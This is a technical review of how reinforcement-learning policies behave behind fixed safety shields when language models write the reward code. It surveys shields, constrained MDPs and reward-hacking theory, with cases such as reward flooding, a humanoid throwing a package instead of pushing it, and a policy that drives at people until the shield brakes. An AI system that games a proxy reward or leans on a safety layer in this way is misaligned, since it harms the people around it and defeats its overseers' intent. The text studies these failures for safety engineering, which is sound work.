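# How strongly optimized policies behave behind a fixed safety shield when a language model wrote the reward

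## The reward program, the policy and the fixed safety layer

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each step, and changes over many attempts so that the total reward goes up. People used to write the reward by hand, but language models can now write it too, as a short piece of code based on a description of the task. That code need not contain safety rules, since engineers can put them in a separate layer that blocks dangerous actions or limits how much danger the trained system may encounter. It is still unclear what happens when training strongly optimizes such a reward while the safety layer stays unchanged.

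For example, an engineer might ask a language model to write a reward program for a hospital delivery robot. The model returns a few lines of Python that give ten points for each parcel that reaches its address, add a little for every metre of progress, and subtract a little for every second that passes. The code doesn't cover collisions, because the rule against them is in a shield, a component between the trained software and the wheels that the engineer built before training began. The true objective is what the hospital wants, which includes more than the reward program and the shield cover. Parcels should arrive soon and unbroken, the robot should not park across a fire door, and people should not have to jump out of its way. If the reward program gives more points for dropping a parcel at speed than for setting it down gently, it ranks the two behaviours in the wrong order and is misspecified.

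### The task as a Markov decision process

Researchers usually describe such tasks as a Markov decision process (MDP). The state is everything about the present that affects what happens next, such as the robot's position, its speed and where the people are. An action is something the robot can do in one time step, such as speeding up, keeping its speed or braking. The world then moves to a new state, partly by chance, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less.

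In symbols, an MDP is a tuple $(S, A, P, r, \gamma)$. $S$ and $A$ are the sets of states and actions, $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of landing in $s'$ after taking $a$ in $s$, $r(s,a)$ is the reward, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Training looks for a policy $\pi$ with a high expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

For the robot, the language model supplied only $r$. Optimization strength is how thoroughly training searches for a policy with a high $J$. It grows with the size of the network, the number of training steps, the actions and observations available, and any search over alternative reward programs.

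### Shields and safety filters

The policy proposes an action $a$ in state $s$, and the motors carry out the shield's output, $\phi(s,a)$. Usually the shield leaves the action unchanged, so $\phi(s,a) = a$. When $\phi(s,a) \neq a$, the change is called an override, and the replacement action, such as braking, is called the fallback action.

Control engineers call their version of the shield a safety filter. In *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) reviewed the many varieties and found the same three parts in all of them: a monitor that checks whether the proposed action is safe, a fallback policy that can keep the system safe from its current state, and an intervention scheme that modifies the action if it fails the check. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), a tutorial, keeps that definition. Interventions take two forms, which *Safe Online Learning via Smooth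 Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) calls action replacement and action projection. Replacement substitutes a different action, such as making a robot brake. Projection is gentler because an optimizer picks the safe action closest to the proposed one, so the robot might only slow down slightly.

Shields and filters differ mostly in their mathematics. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers compute shields over a finite simplification of the environment, whereas filters work directly on the original system, which is often continuous.

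Neither requires any information about what it is correcting. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The unconscious pilot was in the position of the policy, and the automatic system, like $\phi$, mapped the current state and a desired input to an actual input.

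When the filter is on during training, it changes what the policy learns from. Oh and colleagues formalize this as a filtered MDP, in which the reward becomes $r(s, \phi(s,a))$ and the next state follows $P(\cdot \mid s, \phi(s,a))$, so the filter is part of the environment. A robot trained this way learns about the hospital and the shield together, including how the fallback action affects its score.

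### Before the action or after it

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) added shields, which already existed for other kinds of reactive software, to the learning loop in one of two positions. A preemptive shield gives the policy a list of allowed actions before it chooses. A post-posed shield lets the policy choose and corrects the choice only if it is unsafe. The policy can also submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one.

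The current names are pre-shield and post-shield. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, write them in terms of a risk for each state and action and a threshold $\delta$. The pre-shield returns the set of allowed actions,

$$\sigma_{\text{pre}}(s) = \{a : \text{risk}(s,a) \le \delta\}$$

and the post-shield is a particular $\phi$:

$$\phi(s,a) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \text{risk}(s,a) \le \delta \\ f(s,a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

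The engineer chooses the function $f$, which selects the fallback action. This function can select a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action available, or the safe action that the policy rates highest. Any of these can satisfy the same safety rule, but they may leave the robot in quite different places.

When a post-shield replaces the policy's proposed action, such as "faster", with a safe one, such as "brake", it is unclear which action should get the reward that followed. Alshiekh and colleagues considered two answers. One is to punish the proposed action during training, which discourages it but doesn't guarantee that it disappears from the final policy. The other is to give the proposed action the reward that followed the substitute. An optimal policy may well then keep proposing unsafe actions, because the shield replaces each one with a safe one. They concluded that the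 shield has to stay on after training in both cases.

### How engineers compute a shield

The inputs are a specification, which lists what must never happen, and a model of how the world changes. Suppose the robot travels at 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. In each step it changes its speed by at most one and then moves that many cells. There is an obstacle some number of free cells ahead, and the specification's only requirement is that the robot never hit it.

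The computation works backward from collisions. It starts with the states in which every action causes an immediate collision, which are speed 2 with no free cells and speed 3 with zero or one. (At speed 3 with one free cell, even braking carries the robot forward two cells.) It then adds any state in which every action leads either to a collision or to a state already on the list. This adds speed 3 with two free cells, because braking uses up both cells and leaves the robot at speed 2 with none. Another pass adds no states, so the list is complete.

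The shield blocks every action that leads to a state on this list and allows all others. At speed 2 with four free cells, "faster" would move the robot three cells and leave one free, so it would not collide in that step. But speed 3 with one free cell is on the list, so the shield blocks "faster" and allows the other two actions.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes the general version, which models other people and machines as an opponent that may make the worst possible move. A state is dangerous if this opponent can force a violation whatever the agent does. Finding the dangerous states takes time proportional to the size of the model.

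A specification can imply limits that it does not state. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and takes in up to 2 litres a second while its valve is open. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Their shield keeps the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. This limit is not written in the specification, but follows from it because three seconds of inflow could add six litres. The heater's energy use, which the learner is supposed to minimize, is not part of the shield.

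All of this holds only while the world matches the model. The game that Alshiekh and colleagues solve to compute the shield counts any departure from the model as a win for the system, so the proof of correctness does not cover those cases. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep an agent out of every state marked "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly. If the hospital robot's sensors miss a glass door, the shield treats the door as free corridor.

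Sometimes no action is perfectly safe, so the shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) blocks an action only when it makes a violation too likely compared with the safest action available. In the formulas of Pranger and Könighofer above, the risk of an action is the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action now and behaves as safely as possible afterwards. The policy does not have to behave that way afterwards. Könighofer and colleagues show with a small example that such a shield may permit the same acceptable risk at every step, and the shielded policy can then fail the specification over a whole episode. For instance, twenty independent risks of 1 per cent give about an 18 per cent chance of at least one violation.

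The threshold also determines how permissive the shield is, meaning how few safe actions it blocks. In one of their demonstrations, a simulated drone delivered packages among buildings while wind pushed it off course with a probability of 5 per cent. With a tolerated risk of zero over 20 steps, the drone learned to fly the long way round and earned less reward. With a tolerated risk of 3 or 5 per cent, it kept to the gap between the buildings, a little further from the walls than the unshielded drone, and ended with a higher reward than with no shield or the zero-risk shield. The shields in this experiment were fixed, but the researchers wrote the simple reward themselves and did not compare weak optimizers with strong ones, only shields with one another.

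### Limits on total cost

A constrained Markov decision process leaves single actions alone and restricts the policy as a whole. Next to the reward it has a cost function $c(s,a)$, which might be 1 for each collision and 0 otherwise, and a cost limit $d$. In the standard form, which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) set out in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, the problem is

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

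If there are several kinds of cost, each has its own limit. For episodes of finite length, one can set $\gamma = 1$ in the cost, which makes $J_C$ the expected total cost per episode.

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) works through a common solution method that folds the costs into a penalized reward $r - \lambda c$. Unlike the fixed weight in an ordinary collision penalty, $\lambda$ is adjusted to find a value at which the policy respects the limit. A high final $\lambda$ means the policy had to give up a lot of reward to reduce the cost.

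The limit applies to an expectation. With a limit of 0.1 collisions per episode, a robot satisfies the constraint whether it has one collision in every tenth episode or none in 99 episodes and ten in the hundredth. Oh and colleagues object that this can permit rare but catastrophic failures, and they require the probability of failure to be exactly zero. They describe their problem as the limiting case of a constrained MDP in which the allowance goes to zero.

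### What "fixed" means

A fixed shield always applies the same function $\phi$, but its response depends on the situation. It brakes the robot near a trolley and leaves it alone in an empty corridor. The engineer sets the specification, the model, the threshold and the fallback rule before training, and none of them changes in response to what the policy learns. Pranger and Könighofer's tool computes all the risk values once, offline, and stores them. For a cost limit, $c$ and $d$ are fixed, while the weight $\lambda$ may change throughout training.

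There is a good technical reason to keep the shield fixed. Könighofer and colleagues note that learning algorithms that converge on an ordinary MDP also converge with a shield, provided that its corrections do not change over time. If $\phi$ keeps changing, so does the problem the policy is trained to solve. Adaptive shields exist, and they might tighten the threshold when a policy starts to operate near unsafe states and relax it as the policy becomes more proficient. A fixed shield does not adjust, so a policy that has learned a high-reward behavior near the boundary will meet the same boundary on every later attempt.

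### Why the safety rules stay outside the reward

Adding a collision penalty to the language model's reward code would be easier than using a separate safety layer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against relying on such a penalty, because an agent facing a penalty of 100 may still choose a collision if it expects to gain more elsewhere. The penalty's effect also depends on how likely a collision is. Suppose a shortcut past a busy doorway saves time worth half a point and carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting someone. The expected penalty is a tenth of a point, so a policy that maximizes the reward takes the shortcut.

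*SARC* (2026), a paper on software agents, uses an example with a single choice between a safe and a risky action to argue that a finite penalty cannot in general preserve both the original objective and a hard constraint. Any penalty above 500 would be large enough for this particular doorway, but someone has to choose the penalty before anyone knows from training which shortcuts exist and how much reward they earn. Setting a very high penalty as a precaution has drawbacks, because large penalty coefficients can make the training signal noisier and the resulting policies overly conservative, according to *CSPO* (2026).

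Keeping the safety mechanism separate can also make verification easier. Hobbs and colleagues argue that such a mechanism is generally simpler to verify than the controller it guards, and that engineers need not repeat the work when the controller changes. Jansen and colleagues could leave rewards out of their safety model, which made it at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than a full model of the system. For the hospital this looks like a large practical gain, because the engineer can request a tenth version of the reward program and retrain the robot on it without changing the shield. Oh and colleagues prove that, under an idealized filter, this separation does not reduce long-run reward.

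Designing the shield separately from the task also has a drawback. Its designers have to foresee every harm that the task might give a policy reason to cause, and the shield will not cover any they leave out. Hobbs and colleagues say that such mechanisms should add to confidence in a system but cannot replace some confidence in the main controller. A reward program that nobody has examined closely gives little reason for confidence in the policy trained on it.

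### Three measures of protection

The statement that a safety layer "works" can mean at least three things.

The narrowest measure is the rate of named violations, which is how often something mentioned in the specification or the cost function happens while the safety layer is on. For the robot, this is the number of collisions per thousand episodes. It is the easiest figure to collect, and experiments on shields routinely report it.

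The remaining harm is everything that still happens with the safety layer on and is bad by the standard of the true objective. It includes named harms that get through the layer and unnamed harms, which no constraint mentions, such as broken parcels and a blocked fire door. Neither the reward program nor the shield can measure this harm, so a person has to judge what the robot did against the true objective.

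The benefit is a difference. If $U$ is the true outcome, with higher values better, then

$$B = U(\text{with the layer}) - U(\text{without the layer})$$

The benefit $B$ can be negative, for instance if the robot's emergency stops repeatedly leave it blocking the fire door. "Without the layer" can also mean either switching off the shield for a policy trained with it or training a second policy that never had one. These policies may behave very differently, so a value of $B$ is hard to interpret without knowing which comparison produced it. A cost limit acts through training, so its benefit can only be measured by training a second policy without it.

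The three measures do not always change together. Suppose a lightly trained robot causes 50 units of harm a week without the shield and 10 with it, a heavily trained robot causes 200 without it and 60 with it, neither ever collides while the shield is on, and the two are otherwise equal. The rate of named violations is zero for both robots, but the shield's benefit is 140 units for the heavily trained robot and 40 for the lightly trained one, and the harm remaining in the hospital is six times as high with the heavily trained robot.

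## What rewards written by language models get wrong

The engineer in the hospital example asked for one reward program and used what came back. Researchers seldom stop at one, because the first program may crash, or may run but train a useless policy. They usually automate a loop in which a language model writes several reward programs, a computer trains a policy on each, and the model receives the results and tries again. Any error that survives this loop ends up in the policy behind the safety layer, so the method for selecting programs matters.

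### The Eureka loop

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *EUREKA*, introduced the loop that later researchers extend or use as a baseline. Their system, Eureka, used GPT-4 to write rewards for simulated robots. A person supplies a sentence describing the task, the source code of the simulator, and a task score $F$ that rates a finished policy. On 20 of their 29 tasks, $F$ recorded only whether a pair of robot hands had succeeded. A score like that is hard to train on directly, since a policy that never succeeds by luck gets zero every time and has nothing to learn from. The search therefore looks for a reward program $R$ that gives more guidance along the way and leads to a high score at the end:

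$$\max_R \; F\big(\mathcal{A}(R)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}(R)$ is the policy that training produces from $R$. For the hospital robot, $F$ might be the number of parcels delivered per hour, which is easier to count than everything the hospital wants but leaves out much of it.

The loop starts with a script that copies the parts of the simulator code that define the state and actions, leaving out any existing reward. GPT-4 receives this code with the task description and general formatting advice, so it has the names of the variables it can use, such as fingertip positions.

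The language model then writes 16 reward programs independently. Some will crash, but probably not all of them. If each had an even chance of crashing, all 16 would crash in about one batch in 65,000. The system trains a separate policy on each program that runs, using the same learning algorithm and settings each time. It keeps the program whose policy gets the highest task score.

The system then gives GPT-4 written feedback. Each reward program has to return its separate terms as well as their total, so the system can record how every term changed during training. It lists these values as text, next to the task score at the same points. The task score alone would show that a program had failed, but not which term caused the failure. GPT-4 receives this text with the best program and writes 16 revised programs, in which it may change a constant, rewrite a term or add a new one. Each search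 lasts five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, producing up to 400 reward programs for each task.

*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up on moving policies from simulation to real robots, includes one of these rounds in full. The task was to keep a four-legged robot balanced on a yoga ball. The first program penalized abrupt changes of action with a weight of 0.1, and the task score averaged about 116 over training. After reading the feedback, GPT-4 raised that weight to 0.5, doubled the reward for staying high enough and gave that reward a smoother shape. The average score rose to about 408. Dividing the logged penalties by their weights and by the episode lengths shows that the robot's actions also changed about 40 per cent less from step to step by the end of training.

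Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83 per cent of the 29 tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52 per cent. The search selected rewards using $F$, the same measure used in this comparison, so the result is good evidence that the loop can raise a task score but weak evidence about anything the score doesn't measure. The experiments had no safety layer.

### The loop in 2026

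Two papers from 2026 keep the same cycle but use newer models, far fewer candidates and more informative feedback.

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) compares its system, RDA, with a rerun of the Eureka procedure using GPT-5. Both used five rounds, with four candidates per round for tabletop tasks and eight for a simulated humanoid. RDA first splits the instruction into subtasks. After each training run, GPT-5 scores each subtask from 0 to 1 from videos of the policy and writes an explanation of the score. RDA keeps the program with the best average video score rather than the best task score, and uses the explanations to guide the next revision.

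Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, built a loop that needs much less computation, with one to four calls to a language model and short trial runs of 500 episodes on ordinary processors. The system runs a few automatic checks for problems. For instance, if the average reward is above 0.5 but the policy succeeds less than 20 per cent of the time, the system sends the language model a warning that the policy may be collecting reward without doing the task.

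Their main tests used Claude Haiku 4.5 and a set of small grid worlds. In one, DoorKey, an agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. With only the environment's own reward for finishing, the agent succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time. A single machine-written program raised the success rate to 58.3 per cent, and the full loop raised it to 97.6 per cent.

Much of that last gain probably came from a better prompt. Wang and colleagues ran a stricter comparison in which the first request already included a complete description of the environment and a list of common mistakes. They also added two stronger models and a second task, KeyCorridor. The figures are success rates in per cent, averaged over ten runs:

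| Model | Task | First program | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey | 79.2 | 94.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1 | 46.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | DoorKey | 91.1 | 99.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2 | 99.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey | 99.5 | 99.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7 | 77.9 |

Success rose in five of the six comparisons and fell in one, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The two stronger models wrote better first programs than Haiku on both tasks, though two small tasks are not enough to rank models. With the shorter prompt, Haiku sometimes mixed up the numbers that stand for actions or used data fields that did not exist, but every program the researchers tested that was written from the complete description passed their automatic checks for such mistakes.

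The choice of reward program can affect success far more than random variation between training runs. Wang and colleagues took five reward programs for DoorKey and trained five policies on each. They attributed about 96 per cent of the variation in success to the program, though with so few runs the share could plausibly be as low as 66 per cent. An engineer who tests one generated program thoroughly therefore learns little about how the next one will perform.

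Both papers are useful here for what they show about the rewards, though neither includes a shield, a safety filter or a cost limit. The rewards' remaining errors fall into roughly four kinds.

### Missing safety terms

A language model writes the reward from a task description and some code, and both may leave out what could break. In one DrEureka experiment, GPT-4 received only an instruction to make a four-legged robot run forward at exactly 2 metres per second. The winning program had three terms, one rewarding the right speed, one penalizing abrupt changes of action, and one penalizing rotation of the body.

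The human engineers' reward for the same robot had twelve terms, including penalties for collisions, high motor torque and pushing joints past their limits. So GPT-4 added some caution that the prompt didn't ask for, but it left out most of what the engineers had penalized.

The search does little to restore missing safety terms. Ma and colleagues point out that a simulated robot can often score higher by overworking its motors or moving unnaturally, because wearing out the motors carries no penalty in simulation. A reward program with a torque penalty therefore tends to produce a lower task score than one without it, so selecting by task score can remove a safety term that the language model included.

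### Rewards for almost succeeding

Most generated rewards give partial credit for getting closer to the goal, because many tasks would be too hard to learn without it. But if a near miss earns almost as much reward as a success, the policy gains little by finishing the task.

A student project for a Stanford course on reinforcement learning offers a small example. The students trained a simulated Fetch robot arm for up to 500,000 steps on rewards written by GPT-4o and tested each final policy in 100 episodes. In a task called Slide, the arm has to push an object so that it slides to a target. GPT-4o's first reward was

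$$r = -\lVert x_{\text{object}} - x_{\text{target}} \rVert - 0.01\,\lVert a \rVert$$

which is the distance still to go plus a small charge for large actions, with a minus sign in front. There is no bonus for arriving. The policy succeeded in 14 per cent of episodes, and the correlation between an episode's total reward and its success was only 0.28. Revision in the style of Eureka raised the success rate to 64 per cent and the correlation to 0.87.

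The missing bonus is probably not the whole explanation. Apart from the small penalty for actions, this formula still gives the highest reward when the object rests on the target, so some of the failures may have happened because the task was hard to learn. Because the correlation was low, anyone watching the reward during training would have had a poor idea of how often the robot succeeded.

On the second task, PickAndPlace, movement became less careful as success rose. The students added KL regularization to the revised reward. This is a penalty that grows as the policy's choices move away from those of a reference policy, here one trained on a plain success signal. Success rose from 52 to 93 per cent, but jerk violations, the share of steps in which the commanded action changed too abruptly, also rose, from 24.4 to 57.5 per cent. Penalizing rough motion directly cut jerk violations on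 Slide from 14.3 to 4.8 per cent with almost no loss of success, but on PickAndPlace it reduced success to 3 per cent.

This is student work on two simulated tasks, and its safety measures are proxies based on the robot's commands rather than on forces or collisions. It used no external shield, so the results cannot show how often one would have intervened. They do show that a policy can become much better at the task while moving more roughly, which the success rate alone would not reveal.

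Rewarding partial progress can also make an agent less successful than giving no partial credit. In a grid world where the agent has to get past lava, Wang and colleagues measured 64.4 per cent success with the environment's own reward and 38.2 per cent with a single reward program written by Haiku. Revision raised the latter to 54.4 per cent.

### Terms with the wrong scale

A sensible reward term can do damage if it is too large. One of Haiku's programs for DoorKey gave the agent 0.02 points for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal only about 5 per cent of the time. If the goal is worth one point, fifty steps forward earn as much. Reaching the goal also ends the episode, while an agent that walks in circles can keep collecting points until time runs out. Wang and colleagues call this reward flooding and count it among the most damaging failures they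 saw. They less often found bonuses too small to guide learning.

There is a known way to give extra reward without this problem, called potential-based shaping. The designer picks a function $\Phi$ that rates how promising each state is, and pays the agent for changes in that rating:

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

With potential-based shaping and $\gamma = 1$, an agent that walks in a circle gets no net shaping reward, because the gains and losses cancel when it returns to its starting point. A fixed reward of 0.02 per step would instead keep accumulating. Potential-based shaping provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but nothing in these reward-writing loops makes a language model use it, and Wang and colleagues did not require it.

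The automatic check for high reward with low success can catch flooding, but it also raises false alarms. On running tasks, which have no yes-or-no measure of success, the check went off every time, and the language model responded by removing useful terms from the reward.

Safety terms can have the wrong shape too, and Ma and colleagues happen to print an example in their paper on Eureka. They use the program to illustrate how revision changes a reward. It trains a robot hand to turn an object to a target orientation, and in a revision GPT-4 added a term named "angular velocity penalty". When the object's turning speed $\omega$ is above 0.5, the program subtracts

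$$0.2\,e^{-5(\omega - 0.5)}$$

and below 0.5 it subtracts nothing. Just above the threshold the penalty is about 0.2. At a speed of 1.5 it is about 0.001. Once the object is turning faster than 0.5, speeding up further makes the penalty smaller, which is the reverse of what the name suggests. The feedback might not expose the mistake, because the logged penalty is close to zero both when the object turns slowly and when it spins very fast. A person skimming the code would see a penalty on speed and could easily assume that speed was under control.

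### A high score for the wrong behaviour

Sometimes the reward program does what the search selected it for, but the task score is flawed. One of Lee and colleagues' tasks required a humanoid to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact, and push it to a goal location. The benchmark measured success by whether the package reached the goal. Under the reward that Eureka found with GPT-5, the humanoid threw the package to the goal instead of pushing it.

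Eureka received the full instruction, including the words about maintaining contact. But its feedback was numerical, and a throw and a push that both reach the goal can produce the same numbers. The hospital robot could similarly toss each parcel the last two metres if the delivery count depends only on where parcels end up. A shield built to prevent collisions with people would not stop it as long as nobody was in the way.

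RDA ran into a related problem on the same task and partly corrected it. One of its early policies leaned its torso against the box and shoved. The task score was perfect, but the rating for following the instruction was only 0.30 out of 1. According to the video analysis, the hands barely touched the box. GPT-5 then multiplied the reward for forward motion by the contact of whichever hand was touching less, so shoving with the torso no longer earned that reward. By the end of the search, the rating had reached 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka and 0.08 for the human-written reward.

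RDA averaged 0.70 on following instructions across the four humanoid tasks, and Eureka averaged 0.47. The gap was smaller on the twelve shorter tabletop tasks, where RDA averaged 0.95 and Eureka 0.87. A gripper can pick up a cube wrongly in fewer ways than a humanoid can move a box wrongly, which may be why the task score was a better guide on the tabletop tasks. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that RDA completed some tasks less often than Eureka, even though it followed instructions better on average.

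GPT-4.1 gave these ratings after watching five videos of each policy. RDA uses GPT-5, a model from the same company, to select its rewards, so GPT-4.1 may favour RDA. But recognising the throw does not take fine judgement, and the video feedback had a large effect in a test on two tasks, where adding it to an improved version of Eureka raised the rating from 0.35 to 0.82.

Lee and colleagues also varied the number of candidates per round. RDA's average rating on those two tasks was 0.46 with one candidate and 0.84 with eight, so more search over reward programs helped when candidates were selected by the behaviour they produced. The amount of search is one form of optimization strength, tested here with machine-written rewards but without a safety layer.

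### Safety instructions in the prompt

Ma and colleagues developed DrEureka so that policies trained on Eureka's rewards would work on real robots, where overworked motors do matter. They put the safety requirements into the prompt and had GPT-4 balance all the reward terms. They had considered adding safety terms to the winning reward afterwards, but a person would have had to define those terms, which might have interacted badly with the rest of the program. If their scale was too large, the robot could become so cautious that it hardly did anything.

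For the running robot, the longer prompt explained that the policy would run on real hardware and should be steady, with its torso about 0.34 metres up and level, and its legs moving smoothly within the limits of their joints. The final program multiplied five terms:

$$r = r_{\text{speed}} \cdot r_{\text{height}} \cdot r_{\text{level}} \cdot r_{\text{joints}} \cdot r_{\text{smooth}}$$

Each term lies between 0 and 1, and $r_{\text{joints}}$ drops to 0 whenever a joint passes its limit. Because the terms are multiplied, the robot then gets no reward for that step, however well it is running. If the terms were added, extra speed could make up for the violation.

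The experiments also used domain randomization, training the policy under many values of friction, mass and other physical quantities so that it can cope with the real ones. Two of the policies were trained without it, and comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of the safety instruction. On a real five-metre track, the policy from plain Eureka did not move forward, while the policy from the reward with the safety instruction averaged 1.21 metres per second and covered 4.17 metres. With domain randomization added, the average rose to 1.66 metres per second, compared with 1.32 for the human-designed setup.

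This comparison rests on one winning reward program from each kind of prompt, so luck in the search may account for part of the difference. The instruction also included engineering advice, such as the right height for the torso, and the researchers measured speed and distance rather than damage. The result is good evidence that the longer prompt led to a gait that works on a real robot, but weaker evidence about how safe that gait is.

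Another result from the same experiments suggests that the instruction did not guarantee safe behavior. The researchers kept the reward with the safety terms but let GPT-4 choose the randomization ranges without useful guidance about which values were feasible. Of the 16 resulting policies, 15 moved jerkily and dangerously, and many immediately triggered the motor controller's power protection, a simple safety layer that cut the power regardless of the reward. But this layer acted only on finished policies, and the researchers did not vary the optimization strength, so the experiments did not test a policy optimized against a fixed shield.

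Unlike a shield, a safety instruction in the prompt influences which reward programs GPT-4 writes. The search still chooses among them by the task score, which for the running robot measured only how close its speed was to 2 metres per second. It could therefore select a program with weaker safety terms if the robot ran closer to that speed. Even if the selected program has safety terms, later gains can outweigh them, as with the collision penalty in the hospital example, because the robot loses at most one step's reward when it passes a joint limit.

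A prompt can include qualities that are hard to write as a rule about single actions, such as a steady gait, and the policy can learn them during training instead of depending on the shield's corrections. But a person still has to think of each requirement. The five terms in DrEureka's running reward match the requests in the prompt almost one for one. The prompt did not mention collisions or motor torque, which the human engineers had penalized, and the final reward has no term for either.

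## What optimization strength means and what it does to a flawed reward

A reward program with no term for collisions or motor torque does damage only when training finds a policy that earns more reward by colliding or overworking the motors. Whether training finds such a policy depends on the optimization strength. Light training might give the hospital a robot that drives slowly and delivers most of its parcels, while heavier training on the same program might produce one that throws them. But stronger optimization can mean several things, which may not all have the same effect.

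### The components of optimization strength

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, call optimization strength "optimization power" and define it as the range of policies a learner can effectively search. In their account, four things determine that range. A larger network can represent more complicated policies. More training steps bring the policy closer to the best one the network can represent. Finer control over actions lets a robot slow down by 3 per cent, for example, instead of only braking or not braking. Better observations let its behaviour depend on more detail, such as whether anyone is standing behind a door.

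Extra training steps move a policy towards higher reward within the set of policies that were already possible. A finer brake or a new camera makes new policies possible, which may be good or bad. With a finer brake, the hospital robot could stop more gently, or it could learn to stop a centimetre from someone's foot.

### One search inside another

All four components belong to the inner optimizer, the algorithm that trains a policy on one reward program. A loop like Eureka adds an outer optimizer, which searches over reward programs and becomes stronger with more candidates and rounds. A flaw in the task score misdirects this outer search, just as a flaw in the reward program misdirects the inner one.

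A strong outer search is likely to find even rare programs. Suppose one in twenty generated programs trains a policy that gets an unusually high task score by bad means. The chance of at least one such program is 56 per cent among 16 independent candidates and 98 per cent among 80. The search will then select it because it has the highest score. More candidates helped Lee and colleagues' system, as described above, but their search selected programs based on the observed behaviour of the resulting policies.

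How strongly the inner search optimizes during selection also matters. To save computation, a loop may test each candidate reward program with a short training run, then train a policy on the winner for much longer. A flawed program can look harmless in the short test because the policy has not yet learned to exploit the flaw.

If the loop scores its candidates with the shield on, it could also select a reward whose success depends on the shield, even though nobody asked for one. Suppose one reward program for the hospital robot trains a policy that slows down near people and delivers 20 parcels an hour with or without the shield. Another trains a policy that drives at people at full speed until the shield brakes. This second policy delivers 24 parcels an hour with the shield and hits people without it. If the task score counts parcels delivered with the shield on, the loop keeps the second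 program.

This is an inference from how the selection works, not an experimental finding. How often it happens would depend on how much the fallback action slows the robot, since a shield that halts it for a long time would lower the reckless policy's score. An engineer could check for it in simulation by scoring the winning policy again with the shield off.

### What makes a reward hackable

Thorough training is only a problem if the reward program is misspecified. Researchers call the reward used in training the proxy, because it stands in for the true objective, and they call a policy's score under the true objective its true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, say that a proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

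$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

Going from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point under the true reward. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, so the proxy and the true reward are a hackable pair. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, the pair is unhackable as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never does, because no plan with a higher proxy score then has a lower true reward.

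That proviso no longer holds if the robot may also choose at random. It could then clean the kitchen every day and the attic on nine days out of ten, for an average proxy score of 0.9 and an average true score of 1.9. A robot that cleans only the attic every day scores 1 on both, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all policies, including those that choose at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same score.

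Almost any reward program with a missing term is therefore hackable. Adding a shield doesn't fix this in general, because the shielded task is itself an MDP and the theorem holds however the environment responds to actions. To prevent hacking, the shield would have to remove every disagreement between the two rewards. That might be possible if they disagreed only about collisions, but a reward program that ignores broken parcels stays hackable behind a perfect collision shield.

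The researchers acknowledge that their definition is very strict. It counts pairs of policies that no training run would visit, and a hackable reward is far from certain to cause hacking. They suggest limiting either the set of policies or the amount of optimization, and they leave the frequency and severity of hacking as questions for experiments.

### Nine flawed rewards and larger networks

Pan and colleagues ran such experiments in four simulated environments, where a policy controlled cars on a highway, set social distancing rules during a pandemic, gave insulin to a patient with diabetes, or played the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards by hand and paired each with a true reward. Some proxies gave a legitimate concern too little weight, some replaced the intended quantity with a similar one, and some measured the right quantity in only part of the area that mattered.

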